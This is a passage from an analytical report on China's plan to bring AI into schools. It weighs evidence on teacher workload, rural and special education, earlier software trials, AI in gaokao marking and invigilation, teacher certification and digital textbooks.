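The schools' figures are not independent of the companies either. Beijing's 2024 work plan for AI in education encourages schools and AI firms to become partners, and the casebook's editors wanted projects that others could copy. None of these schools compared its teachers with colleagues who worked without the tools. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. No. 15 gives the share of work marked automatically as 75% in its text and 90% in a table. In the text, marking a quiz takes 30 minutes both before and after the change, while the table shows a fall from 60 minutes to 30.

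Individual teachers' accounts have similar problems. Xu Sijie, a maths teacher in Shenzhen, told Liang that a marking machine saves at least an hour and a half a day, and five to six hours a week. The daily saving would add up to at least seven and a half hours over five days, so the two figures agree only if Xu has marking to do on three or four days a week. Li, the teacher in Chengdu, once needed more than ten hours to prepare a 40-minute science lesson and found it easier to prepare again with AI. But Li was new to the job the first time, had already taught the lesson by the second, and does not say how long the second preparation took.

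The largest survey, an assessment of 530,000 teachers in 19 provincial-level regions, gives little information about how many hours AI saves. Zou (2026) reports in *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* that 81% of the teachers said AI saves preparation time, but only 14.77% used it every day and fewer than 20% used it throughout the teaching process. So even if iFlytek's figure holds for the teachers in its trial, the average Chinese teacher does not use AI nearly enough to save that much time.

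No. 20 provides some of the most useful data, because it counted how often teachers used its homework system. Its maths teachers set 24 assignments with it in September 2024, 42 in October, 14 in November and seven in December. The fall may have an innocent explanation, such as revision before examinations, but the school does not give one. The school also credits AI with saving 450 minutes of marking English essays over a term, or a little over 20 minutes a week. That is far less than four hours, though the school does not say how many teachers shared the saving, and essays are only part of their marking.

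### Whether checking eats up the savings

A tool reduces a teacher's work only if checking and correcting its output takes less time than doing the task by hand. In Guangming Daily, Zhang Weichun, of a national association for educational technology, sensibly suggests that teachers can hand over routine, repeatable work in which they can spot a mistake at a glance. Spelling tests clearly qualify, but essays are harder to check. Hongzhi says its essay marking is over 90% accurate but does not explain what counts as accurate. If a tenth of the marks were wrong, a class of 40 would have four wrongly marked essays, and the teacher would have to read all 40 to find them.

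AI also creates new work. Jin Wenyang, a physics teacher in Tianjin, used to go through a whole test paper with the entire class. Jin now has AI write a study plan for each pupil, and a teacher checks every plan before it goes out. The pupils probably get better advice, but teachers have dozens of plans to read after each test. In the new version of Sparklight, teachers can also record comments on pupils' behaviour and award points, which feed a virtual class pet. In some schools, companies do part of the extra work. At No. 20, company employees charge and look after the tablets in the AI study room, and it is unclear who would do this if every school had such a room.

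Supporters reply that teachers can choose how to use the time. Dong Yue spends the hours saved on marking code on lesson planning, individual guidance and training. This may well help students, but it doesn't shorten the working day, and the five bodies promised lighter burdens as well as greater efficiency. Teachers may also get worse at checking. Experts told Guangming Daily that teachers who constantly adjust their lessons to AI's standards may lose their own judgement. Jin recommends planning a lesson before consulting AI and continuing to write some test questions without it.

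### More drilling or less

Critics can also argue that these systems work best with short exercises that have one right answer, which gives schools that rely on them a reason to set more. Such exercises are easy to mark and provide the data for choosing the next one. At Beijing No. 2 High School, English teachers responded to weak results with a three-step drill. Students read words aloud until the software gave them a score of 90%, spelled them from dictation until they reached 100%, and then read a passage aloud until they reached 90%. They could repeat each step as often as they liked. Students surveyed at the school found the exercises modelled on examinations the most helpful.

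The same technology could also reduce drilling. A pupil who gets three questions right can move on instead of doing the same 20 as everyone else on a printed worksheet. AI can also help with less mechanical lessons. At No. 13, Zhang Meiya used it to develop cases about smart-home privacy and fake news for a lesson on citizens' rights and duties. Zhang Weichun argues that the order matters most: pupils exercise their judgement if they write a first draft before asking AI for comments, but learn only to change the wording if they start from AI's draft.

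So far, the casebook gives more support to the critics. No. 20 introduced its system partly to comply with the "double reduction" policy, which requires schools to cut homework, but it does not report whether its pupils now spend less time on homework. No. 15 reports that independent study, much of it exercises that the software recommends, rose from 30 to 50 minutes a day, and the school lists this among its successes.

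## Rural schools and special education

Teachers can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they know the subject, and many rural schools lack such teachers. Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui province in eastern China, uses AI to make up for this shortage. Headmaster Yang Tianliang told Reuters for *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* that AI generates the lessons in core subjects for the school's 4,000 pupils, who come mostly from migrant workers' families.

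Each pupil follows a personalised lesson on a tablet. The school uses Alibaba's Qwen and models from ByteDance and Z.AI to generate the text, images, videos and interactive parts. When pupils get stuck, an AI agent asks them questions instead of giving the answer. Yang values the agent because it never tires and never makes a pupil feel stupid for asking something basic. The school has also added small-group projects to get pupils to talk to each other more.

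### The rise in university admissions

Yang says this approach helped raise the school's university admission rate from below 60% to 90% in recent years. Reuters could not verify the figures. Even if they are right, several other things could explain much of the rise:

- **Intake.** The zhongkao sorts pupils into senior high schools of differing quality. A school with a growing reputation can attract pupils with higher scores, who would have done better anyway.
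- **Counting.** The rate depends on whether "university" includes three-year vocational colleges, and on whether the school counts pupils who leave before the gaokao.
- **Investment.** Between 2021 and 2025 the state ran a programme to revitalise county high schools, which included digital blackboards and other classroom hardware, according to ChinaTalk.
- **Teaching methods.** The group projects may have helped, and they don't require AI.

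The timing also limits how much generative AI can have contributed. ByteDance launched its chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023 (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, 2026). Senior high school lasts three years, so the first pupils who could have used it throughout sat the gaokao in June 2026. If the admission rate was already climbing before then, AI-generated lessons can explain only part of the rise. The school could partly settle the question by publishing, for each year, its pupils' zhongkao scores on entry, how many sat the gaokao and how many won places on bachelor's courses.

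At Tongxin Primary School, in Anhui's mountainous Jinzhai County, it is also hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other support. iFLYTEK has run a "smart classroom" pilot there since 2018, combining AI with new hardware and digital materials, and its *AI-Empowered Rural Education* (2026) credits the pilot with a shift towards more personalised learning. But for about ten years Tongxin has also had help from a leading primary school in Hefei, the provincial capital, more than 200 kilometres away. The two schools teach seven subjects jointly, including English, music and art, according to Anhui Daily's *同心共建，乡村有了“智慧学校”* (2026). Teachers from Hefei also visit to give lessons and train staff, and Tongxin has officially been a campus of the Hefei school since 2021. Families from neighbouring townships now seek out Tongxin, but the Hefei teachers may attract them more than the AI does.

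### What the action plan promises

The action plan has two sentences on poorer regions. In measure 1, the Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies promise to help rural and remote schools use the national platform to offer AI courses. In measure 6, they promise to promote AI in rural schools and in the central and western regions. They want AI to help pupils study independently, spread standard spoken and written Chinese, and make good schooling more evenly available. Neither sentence commits anyone to supplying teachers, tablets or money.

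Some village children still depend on visitors for their first contact with AI. Guangming Daily's *滁州学院：把人工智能带进乡村课堂* (2026) describes a show that student volunteers from Chuzhou University put on in July 2026, with a humanoid robot and a robot dog, in a village committee's meeting room in Anhui. The children enjoyed it, but the volunteers were only visiting, and measure 1 calls for regular courses.

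Whether AI narrows the gap between regions depends on what it replaces. A mediocre AI English lesson may be an improvement for a pupil whose school has no trained English teacher, but it would be a loss if it replaced a good teacher. The risk for rural pupils is that officials will treat AI lessons as a reason to stop recruiting teachers, while pupils in rich cities get both teachers and AI lessons.

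### Standard Chinese in minority-language areas

Mandarin is a second language for many children in Tibetan, Uyghur and other minority areas. Software that corrects their pronunciation as they read aloud could give them practice that a village teacher with a large class can't. Speaking Mandarin gives them access to most of the country's universities and jobs.

Some evidence suggests that software can teach Mandarin. The experiment in *Does computer-assisted learning improve learning outcomes?* covered 57 schools in minority areas of Qinghai, a poor province in the west. Pupils in 26 of them used games to practise Mandarin outside normal school hours, so the sessions took no time away from other subjects or languages. Their results improved compared with those of pupils in the other 31 schools.

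The action plan has no such safeguard. It mentions several languages only in measure 15, on international work, where the five bodies want to share multilingual courses and models with other countries. They do not ask for tools in Tibetan, Uyghur or Mongolian. If schools in these areas rely on AI lessons that exist only in Mandarin, children will hear less of their own language in class, even in subjects such as maths. Pupils who don't yet speak Mandarin well will find those lessons the hardest to follow.

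### Trials of earlier software

Researchers have been testing computer-assisted learning in rural China since well before chatbots. Pupils usually watch short videos, then practise with games and exercises. One of the best-known trials, published in 2014 by Di Mo of Stanford University and others, covered more than 4,000 third- and fifth-graders in 72 rural schools in Shaanxi province. Pupils in the programme had two compulsory 40-minute sessions a week, and their maths scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. That gain would move an average pupil ahead of about seven more pupils in every hundred. Teachers supervising the sessions were not allowed to help with the maths, so the gain did not come from extra teaching.

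A later trial found such gains when a non-governmental organisation (NGO) supplied the software, but not when the government did. Mo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Institutions, Implementation, and Program Effectiveness*, studied 5,574 fourth-graders at 120 primary schools in a poor part of Qinghai, where there was one English teacher for every 178 pupils. They randomly assigned 40 schools to receive English software from the NGO, 40 to receive the same software from the local education authorities, and 40 to receive nothing. After a school year, scores in the NGO's schools had risen by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the schools that received nothing, or about two points on a 100-point test. The estimated effect in the government's schools was −0.07 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

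The two programmes had the same training materials and held sessions about equally often, but the government's schools kept less closely to the rules. The sessions were supposed to replace computer classes, in which pupils learned little more than how to use a mouse and keyboard. But 38% of the government's schools held them in place of English lessons, compared with 18% of the NGO's. (The paper's introduction gives 43% and 14%.) In those schools, the software replaced time with an English teacher instead of adding to it. Education officials were also far less likely than the NGO's staff to call or visit a school to check on progress.

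Mo and colleagues do not claim that these differences caused the result, because they did not assign supervision at random. The team also organised the NGO's programme itself, so it was judging its own work against the government's. Still, the trial suggests the action plan may struggle, because education departments will carry it out much as they did the government programme in Qinghai, where the prefecture sent a directive to the counties and each county put an official in charge.

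It is also unclear how much the computer contributes. *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2024) compared computer-assisted learning with pencil-and-paper work and with no programme, in an experiment with more than 4,000 rural schoolchildren. The computer programme improved results overall, but its advantage over pencil and paper was generally small or nil. Much of the benefit seems to have come from extra practice, which a school could provide with a printed workbook. AI might do better than this older software because it can respond to a pupil's reasoning, but it also needs to be tested against workbooks.

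### Lessons by satellite

The most encouraging results come from a much larger programme. From 2004, the government sent recorded lectures by some of the country's best teachers to rural schools by satellite and on disc. The programme reached more than 100 million pupils and cost 11.1 billion yuan, or roughly 110 yuan per pupil. In the recordings, the teachers spoke slowly and repeated difficult points, while local teachers stayed in the classroom to keep pupils working and fix technical problems.

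Bianchi, Lu and Song (2020), in *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, used survey data on 4,996 people who had lived in rural areas at the age of 12. The programme reached counties in different years, so the economists could compare them even though it was not a randomised trial. Jinzhai, where Tongxin Primary School is, got the lectures in 2004, and Taihu, also in Anhui, got them in 2006. People born in 1990 were young enough to benefit in Jinzhai but had finished junior high school by the time the lectures reached Taihu. Those born in 1988 missed them in both places. The economists subtracted the gap in outcomes between the two counties among people born in 1988 from the gap among those born in 1990. This removes any lasting difference between the counties, leaving an estimate of the programme's effect. They did this for many counties and birth years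 at once.

Seven to ten years later, people who had received the lectures had 0.85 more years of schooling, the economists report in a VoxEU column. They scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Chinese, and they earned 59% more. The extra schooling would explain only a small part of the higher earnings, since economists usually find that an extra year raises pay by around a tenth. Other changes in the same counties may have contributed, although Bianchi and colleagues allowed for several other school reforms of the period.

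The economists conclude that the main cause was access to better teachers, and found little sign that computer classes or better-equipped local teachers made much difference. This supports Tongxin's joint lessons with Hefei more than Funan's AI-generated ones. The lectures were all in Mandarin, and the economists found no press reports of complaints about the language. Because the state controls the press, the lack of reports is weak evidence of how well the lectures worked in minority areas.

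### Generative AI

All these results concern videos and exercises that people prepared and checked in advance. Generative AI can hold a conversation and adapt an explanation to the pupil, but it can also make up facts, and a pupil without a qualified teacher may not notice. The older trials are therefore a better guide to how schools use software than to how much pupils would learn from AI. Strömberg and colleagues read the trials in rural China as showing strong effects only where those in charge followed the rules and monitored use closely.

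There seems to be no published randomised trial of AI-generated lessons in a rural Chinese school. Strömberg and colleagues discuss two trials from 2025, which come from very different places. In one, about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised maths with an AI tutor that could give direct answers. They did better while practising but scored 17% lower in a closed-book exam straight afterwards. In the other, first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in an interactive class.

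Funan's agents answer with questions, so they seem more like the second tutor. But Funan's pupils are teenagers with less preparation than Harvard students, and they can still ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer at home. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, pupils who took up AI on their own did much worse in exams.

A proper trial would not need to be very large. Mo and colleagues calculated that they needed 40 schools in each group to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Yang estimates that at least 200 other Chinese schools are experimenting with systems like his. If the next schools to adopt one did so in random order, researchers could compare early adopters with schools still waiting.

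### Special education

The action plan's one sentence on pupils with disabilities calls for smart devices to help with monitoring, assessment and rehabilitation training, and for more inclusive education. In August 2026, the ministry and six other departments went further with a plan for special education up to 2030. According to Xinhua's *China to explore AI-powered solutions for special education* (2026), they want to explore AI learning companions and AI-assisted teachers, which could help disabled pupils in class and teach children with severe disabilities at home. They also call for better digital equipment in special schools and more material on the national platform, which already has a section for special education.

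Staffing has not kept up with the growth in pupils:

| | 2025 | Increase since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Special education schools | 2,464 | 33% |
| Pupils in special education | 927,000 | 145% |
| Full-time special education teachers | 85,100 | 95% |

These figures imply that the number of pupils per teacher rose from just under nine in 2012 to about 11 in 2025. This ratio differs from class size because many disabled pupils attend ordinary schools, where a teacher with no special training may have one deaf pupil in a class of 40. Software that captions speech could help immediately in such a class.

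A ministry official said that digital provision in special education was still at an early stage, with too few resources and too little use of them, Xinhua reports. In 2025, 97% of disabled children of compulsory school age were enrolled, and the new plan aims to keep enrolment above that level until 2030. This target will not measure progress, because a child can be enrolled and still get very little teaching.

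AI could do the most good and the most harm in home teaching. A learning companion could let a child practise speech or counting every day instead of only when a teacher visits. But many children with severe disabilities can't use a tablet alone, so a parent would have to run the sessions. Local authorities short of staff may also be tempted to cut the visits, much as schools in Qinghai replaced English lessons with software.

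## AI in examinations and teacher certification

In one sentence of measure 8 of the action plan, the Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies promote AI for setting examination questions, composing papers, invigilating and marking. They do not name an examination, so a school could comply by using AI for an end-of-term test. The gaokao is a much harder case, because 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026 (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026) and a few marks can decide which university a candidate gets into. Examination authorities have so far used AI in the gaokao mainly to watch candidates and check on markers.

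### Setting questions and composing papers

CSET's translators call the first task "intelligent essay topic generation". The Chinese term is probably 命题, which means setting examination questions of any kind. Xinhua's *走进2026年高考评卷点* (2026), an account of gaokao marking in several provinces, uses the same word for the team that sets the papers.

A system for setting questions typically starts from a specification, such as a ten-mark question on probability on which an average candidate should score about 60%. A large model drafts the question, a solution and a marking scheme. Another program solves the question independently to check the answer, and subject experts edit or reject the draft. Accepted questions go into a bank, labelled by topic and expected difficulty.

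Composing a paper means choosing questions from the bank. Chinese examiners usually express difficulty as the average share of the marks that candidates earn, so a higher number means an easier question. Suppose a 150-mark paper has 60 marks of questions at 0.8, 60 at 0.6 and 30 at 0.3. Candidates should earn 48 + 36 + 9 = 93 marks on average, or 0.62 of the total. If the examiners want 0.65, the program swaps in easier questions on the same topics. Computers could do this long before large models existed.

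The weak point is the expected difficulty. Examiners can measure it by trying a question out on pupils, but those pupils might leak it. Software can also estimate it from similar old questions, but this works best when the resemblance is close, and the people who set the gaokao try to avoid such questions. In June 2026 the ministry warned families against advertisements for exam questions "predicted" by AI, saying that the content keeps changing (Shan, 2026, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*). Xinhua found AI in use at almost every stage of the gaokao season, from revision to university applications, but gave no example of AI writing or assembling the papers.

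### Marking and the checks on markers

Machines score the multiple-choice questions, and people mark everything else on screen. At Southwest University in Chongqing, staff count the papers, scan them and lock the originals away. The system hides the candidates' names and splits each script into separate answers. Before marking begins, experts test the marking scheme on a sample. In Tianjin, they found that candidates had solved the long maths problems in more than ten ways, and wrote a scheme for each.

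Staff in Guizhou described the next steps to Xinhua:

1. Two markers score the same answer.
2. If their marks differ by no more than a set tolerance, the system averages them.
3. If the gap is larger, a third marker scores the answer, and the system averages the two closest marks.
4. If even those two are too far apart, an expert panel decides.

Suppose an essay is worth 60 marks and the tolerance is five. Marks of 46 and 49 give a result of 47.5, their average. Marks of 42 and 51 are too far apart, so a third marker reads the essay. If that marker gives 49, the result is 50, the average of the two closest marks. If the third mark is 36, the closest pair is still six apart and the essay goes to the panel.

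Averaging two markers' scores reduces random errors. If each marker is typically off by three marks, and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by about 2.1 (3 divided by the square root of 2). Averaging does not reduce errors that both markers share, such as a tendency to overrate essays with famous quotations.

Some provinces use AI to check exam markers' scoring. Li Ya of Southwest University told Xinhua that the system tracks each marker's scoring curve and compares it with the marker's earlier scores and those of colleagues. *“四评制”确保公正 全省2700多名评卷员为高考“加分”* (杨, 王 and 程, 2026) reports that Jiangsu, which has more than 2,700 markers, uses AI to monitor marking data in real time. China Youth Daily's *广东高考评卷引入人工智能技术辅助质检* (2026) reports that Guangdong, which has 6,197 markers, also added AI quality checks to its double marking in 2026.

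Markers can be compared with their colleagues because the system distributes answers at random. Over a few hundred essays, every marker should therefore give almost the same average mark. If essay marks typically vary by eight marks around the mean, the average of 400 essays will typically vary by only 8/√400, or 0.4 marks. A marker whose average is two marks below everyone else's is almost certainly too strict, and a supervisor can step in the same day.

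To check whether markers are giving the right marks to the right essays, which the curve doesn't show, Guangdong's system periodically inserts sample answers into their work. Markers may continue only if they score these acceptably. Close monitoring could also lead markers who worry about standing out to give nearly every essay a middling score, which is hardest on original writers. Supervisors can detect this by checking the spread of each marker's scores as well as the average.

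The press reports from Chongqing, Jiangsu and Guangdong contain no figures on how many markers the software flagged or how often the flags were correct. They also do not describe AI awarding marks for written answers, although the five bodies want to promote "intelligent grading".

The obvious next step would be to replace one of the two markers with AI, which would nearly halve the work. The risk is that the tolerance between markers could hide bias in the AI's marks. If the AI overrated fluent, formulaic essays by four marks out of 60, the gap would often fall within a tolerance of five, so no third marker would be brought in and each of these essays would gain two marks. Across a province, that would move thousands of candidates up or down the rankings. An examination authority could check for such a bias by having AI mark past papers and comparing its marks with the experts' for each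 type of essay.

### Invigilation and false alarms

In 2025 all 15 gaokao sites in Yangjiang, a city in Guangdong, used an AI-assisted invigilation system, Xinhua reports. Candidates there also had to pass through smart security gates and then a metal detector check. Across the country, examination staff used biometric technology to confirm that each candidate was the person who had registered.

Invigilation software generally analyses video from the examination room, tracking each candidate's head and hands to detect movements such as turning round or passing something to a neighbour. It alerts staff to these movements, and a member of staff then checks the recording or the candidate. Xinhua gives no accuracy figure for Yangjiang's system.

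Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms in an examination of this size. Assume that the software wrongly flags 0.1% of honest candidates, catches 90% of those who cheat, and watches all 12.9 million people who registered in 2026. The value of an alarm then depends on how common cheating is:

| Assumed rate of cheating | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
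|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,161 | 12,899 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,610 | 12,887 | 47% |

Most candidates sit six papers. If the 0.1% applied to each paper instead of the whole examination, there would be about 77,000 false alarms.

These numbers are manageable if staff treat an alarm only as a reason to look. With 30 candidates to a room, 12,900 false alarms come to about one for every 33 rooms. If reviewers then dismissed 99% of them, 129 honest candidates would still be accused of cheating, and they would need a way to contest the accusation, with the recording available. Some candidates would also set off more alarms than others. A candidate with a tic, or one who stretches a sore neck, could set off the software in every paper, and may lose marks if an invigilator keeps coming over to check.

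Identity checks can go wrong in a similar way. If face recognition rejected 0.1% of genuine candidates, almost 13,000 people would be held up at the entrance shortly before the exam. Each site therefore needs someone who can check identity cards by hand.

### Switching off answers during the gaokao

AI companies restrict their products during the gaokao. Before the 2026 gaokao, customer service for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, told a newspaper that the app would keep working but would not answer questions from photographs. In 2025 some users who sent images to Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, got the reply that "this function is unavailable during gaokao hours". Kimi and DeepSeek made similar arrangements, according to Shan.

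Photographs are the obvious thing to block because they are the quickest way to get a question out of the examination room. Blocking only the real questions is also difficult. The papers are secret until the examination starts, so companies have no list to compare uploads with, and a gaokao question looks much like one from a pupil's revision. Switching off the whole function for a few hours avoids this problem but inconveniences everyone else who uses it.

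The companies do not seem to have been following a single public rule. Two days before the examination, Baidu said it had received no notice about restricting its chatbot, and an iFlytek employee had no definite information. Xie Yongjiang, a law scholar in Beijing, defends the restrictions, arguing that AI could magnify the smallest loophole in how the examination is organised.

The restrictions make cheating harder, but keeping devices out of the exam room matters more. An accomplice outside could still type the question in or use a foreign service. Several Chinese companies also publish models that people can run on their own computers, and no company can switch those models off. Candidates who bring a phone, smartwatch or smart glasses into the room are guilty of cheating even if the device is off.

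After gaokao scores are released, technology companies compete to help students apply to university. On 25 June 2025 alone, more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. Users enter their score, provincial ranking, subjects and preferences, and get a list of universities and majors. Private consultants can charge tens of thousands of yuan for similar advice, so the assistants could help poorer families most, but these families are also the least likely to have someone who will notice when an assistant gets an admission rule wrong.

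### AI literacy in entrance examinations

Ningxia and Gansu plan to add AI literacy to their entrance examinations by 2027. Reuters does not say which examinations will include it, what format it will take or how much it will count, and neither region seems to have published these details.

The zhongkao is the exam most likely to include AI, because provinces and cities run it themselves, whereas central authorities set the gaokao's main papers. Yinchuan, Ningxia's capital, is a national pilot city for zhongkao reform. A draft five-year plan from its education bureau (银川市教育局), *银川市教育事业发展第十五个五年规划* (2026), proposes adjusting the quotas of senior high places for each junior high school and trying admission by registration or allocation in some areas. The plan promises AI courses and AI training for teachers in separate chapters, but does not mention AI in its zhongkao reforms. Ningxia's regional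 government could still add AI to the exam, but it has little time to do so for summer 2027, because the pupils who will sit that exam began their final year in September 2026.

A test could take several forms, with very different effects:

- **Marks in the total.** Every mark counts towards admission, so families and schools would take AI as seriously as any other subject with the same number of marks.
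- **Pass or fail.** In 2024 Yinchuan tested music this way, as the bureau set out in *2024年银川市初中学业水平考试音乐、美术、书法、综合实践等科目考试方案（试行）* (2024). Schools ran the test themselves. Pupils sang a song from the textbook for 40 marks, sight-read a tune for 30 and gave a performance of their choice for 30, and they passed with 60. An AI test could similarly combine a few questions with a project.
- **An entry in the pupil's record.** Senior high schools can take account of the comprehensive quality evaluation, in which the ministry now wants to include AI literacy. A province could present this as putting AI into admissions without setting a test at all.

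With so little time left, a pass-or-fail test or an entry in the record seems more likely than marks that count towards the total score. Just over 80% of Ningxia's schools offer AI-related courses, according to China Education Daily's *塞上校园“智”变记* (2026), so not all of them are ready for anything more demanding. If the test counted for marks, pupils at the remaining schools could lose a place because their school had never taught the subject.

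### More attention or more cramming

The best argument for a test is that Chinese schools prioritise the subjects that count for admission. A principal choosing between an AI lesson and another maths lesson has good reason to choose maths, whatever the local curriculum requires. A test would give AI a fixed place on the timetable and give schools a reason to assign it competent teachers. It would also help pupils at schools that now teach the least AI, provided the schools had a few years to prepare.

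Counting AI marks towards the total score would encourage cramming, though. If AI were worth ten marks, those marks would matter as much as ten marks in Chinese to the many candidates who score close to the cut-off for a good school, and they would probably be easier to gain. Pupils could memorise definitions of machine learning and the approved answers on ethics in a few weekends. Tutors would sell courses, and schools would use AI lessons for practice papers instead of projects.

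Practical tasks are harder to cram for. In its literacy framework, the ministry suggests case studies and work done with AI, according to Guangming Daily. But such tasks would take a long time to mark in a formal examination. At five minutes each, marking one task for 10,000 pupils would take more than 800 hours, or twice that with double marking. Pupils would also need similar devices and the same AI model, or their results would partly depend on their school's equipment.

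A written AI exam would also be hard to reconcile with the ministry's warning against cramming for its literacy indicators. The warning came two weeks after Reuters published its findings, so Ningxia and Gansu may still change their plans. In the action plan, the five bodies also list "exam-oriented rat races" among the problems they want to prevent, along with fraud and leaks of private data. They seem to have meant AI that helps pupils compete with one another through drilling, but an AI exam could have the same effect.

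The stakes of the zhongkao may also fall. In its June 2026 education plan, the State Council supports trials of admission by registration or allocation, and wants good senior high schools to reserve more places for each junior high school. Yinchuan aims for at least 86% of pupils to go on to academic senior high schools by 2030. Where nearly everyone gets a place, ten marks for AI would still affect which school a pupil attends, but families would have less reason to pay for cramming or care about the test. The test would then be a weaker incentive for schools to teach AI.

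### The teacher qualification examination

In measure 5, the five bodies order the inclusion of AI in the teacher qualification examination and in certification. CGTN's *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026) reported this in its headline on the day the ministry presented the plan, but gave no syllabus, weight or starting date.

The examination has two stages, written papers and an interview. One paper covers professional ethics, education law, general knowledge and basic skills such as reading, writing and handling information. Another covers teaching, and future secondary teachers sit a third on their subject. Candidates who pass the written papers go on to the interview, where they answer set questions, teach a short trial lesson to the examiners and discuss it with them. Local education departments then certify successful candidates who meet the other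 requirements, such as a degree and a certificate in Mandarin.

The trial lesson would be a better place to test candidates on AI than the first paper. Examiners could give candidates an AI-written lesson plan containing a factual error and an exercise too hard for the class, and ask them to correct it before teaching. Teachers already have to do something similar when they use AI to prepare lessons. Adding a few questions on AI to the first paper, under handling information, would be the easiest change, but they would test whether candidates know some terms.

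Many graduates of teacher-training courses no longer take the national certification examination because their universities assess them instead. If the ministry changed only that examination's syllabus, these graduates could become teachers without being tested on AI.

Neither route reaches people who already teach. If schools replaced 3% of their teachers a year and the new content applied from 2027, about 12% of teachers would have been tested on it by the end of 2030. The ministry could reach the rest when they renew their registration, normally every five years, but measure 5 does not mention renewal.

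### Standards, training and assessment

The plan aims to improve existing teachers through training and assessment, and the five bodies promise an AI literacy standard for both. The ministry already has a digital literacy standard for teachers, dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers five areas: attitudes to digital technology, knowledge and skills, use in teaching, social responsibility and professional development. It treats AI as one technology among several and is only a recommendation.

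Much of the old standard could carry over. Protecting pupils' data and choosing suitable teaching material are as important with AI as without it. But when the ministry wrote the standard, teachers mostly had to find digital material and judge whether it was suitable. Now they also have to check explanations that a model has just produced, recognise when a pupil has relied on it instead of thinking, and decide when not to use AI. A new standard would need to describe these abilities precisely enough for an assessor to observe them.

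The main education policies since April have not provided that description. The State Council promised in June to improve teachers' standards, but only in general terms. The November literacy framework is for pupils, though according to Guangming Daily it also requires AI literacy in teachers' initial and in-service training. Training colleges therefore have to plan courses before they know what the standard for teachers will contain.

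The five bodies want "full coverage", with training at different levels for different jobs. A maths teacher might learn to check AI-generated exercises, while a head learns how to buy software and protect data. Full coverage is easy to achieve if an online lecture counts as training. Yinchuan's education bureau is more candid about the difficulty. It writes that some people still don't know how to use digital tools in general, don't want to, aren't able to or don't dare to. A course can help the first group, but the others may need working equipment, a good reason to change their lessons, or an assurance that they won't get into trouble when the software makes a mistake.

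It is also difficult to release teachers for training when nobody can take their classes, and Yinchuan's schools are short of more than 4,000 authorised posts at senior high level alone. A teacher at a county high school in Shandong told Shan that the local authorities promote AI and had organised a competition, but that everything from changing teachers' attitudes to upgrading equipment was "a hard threshold".

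Large-scale assessment could show where training is working. The five bodies encourage localities and schools to test teachers in realistic situations and to base further training on the results. The assessment of 530,000 teachers, fewer than 3% of China's total, shows that testing at this scale is possible. But figures on how often teachers use AI do not show how well they use it, or whether those who do not use it are right not to. An assessor could learn more by testing whether teachers can find two marking mistakes in an essay marked by AI.

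Teachers can admit what they don't know if a poor score leads to extra training, but if it affects promotion, they will prepare for the assessment as pupils do for the zhongkao. The five bodies link the results only to training, but they also want the national and provincial teaching awards to include prizes for smart education projects. Such prizes are likely to favour teachers with something impressive to demonstrate over those who quietly correct the software's mistakes.

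## Digital textbooks, smart MOOCs and the national platform

In measure 12 of the action plan, the Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies call for pilots of digital textbooks, a "new generation" of smart MOOCs and more virtual experiments. They also want to create "future classrooms" and develop human-machine teaching for them.

The ministry had outlined the future classroom a year earlier in its white paper, *中国智慧教育白皮书* (2025). In this classroom, teachers and pupils work together with machines, and some of the learning takes place in simulated settings. The white paper describes a way of teaching more than a type of room, so a school could buy a few screens and claim to have a future classroom.

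In a virtual experiment, pupils change something on a screen and watch the result, which helps when the real experiment would be dangerous, slow or expensive. Nie Xiaolin of iFlytek told Xinhua that teachers had used the company's Sparklight assistant to make one for measuring the height of a bell tower. The usual method is to multiply the distance from the tower by the tangent of the angle of elevation to its top. From 40 metres away and at an angle of 35 degrees, the top is 28 metres above the pupil's eyes. Pupils can repeat this on a screen from ten places in a few minutes. Outdoors, they would also learn that misreading the angle by one degree changes the answer by about a metre, which they wouldn't learn from a simulation with perfect readings.

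### What a digital textbook adds

A digital textbook stores its text, diagrams and exercises as separate parts that software can work with, whereas a scanned textbook is only a set of page images. Pupils can search it, have it read aloud, or drag the corner of a triangle and see that the angles still add up to 180 degrees. The software can mark exercises, and the publisher can correct a mistake in every copy at once. With AI added, pupils can ask for a different explanation and get exercises chosen for them. *政策工具视角下我国数字教材政策的演进逻辑与创新路径* (Jin, Zhong and colleagues; 金牧兰、钟绍春等, 2026) describes digital textbooks as moving rapidly in this direction.

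These features make approval harder. A reviewer can read a printed book from cover to cover, but may not be able to check everything an AI tutor inside a book tells pupils, because it may explain the same point differently to each of them. Chinese officials treat textbooks as a matter for the state, and *数字教材赋能教育强国建设的价值、图景与实践* (李林活、沈萍霞, 2026) calls them an expression of the state's will. National reviewers approve textbooks for national subjects, while provincial authorities approve those for local courses, which include AI.

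The five bodies do not say who will approve digital textbooks. Most likely, textbook reviewers will check the fixed content, and the AI part will go through the security review that measure 16 requires for education large models. But a model could pass that review and still contradict the textbook's explanation of fractions.

Updates raise a similar problem. Joe Liu Cheuk Yin, who heads an AI business association in Macao, complained to Man that curricula take years to develop, approve and revise while new AI tools appear almost monthly. Digital textbooks could be much easier to update, but not if reviewers have to approve every change.

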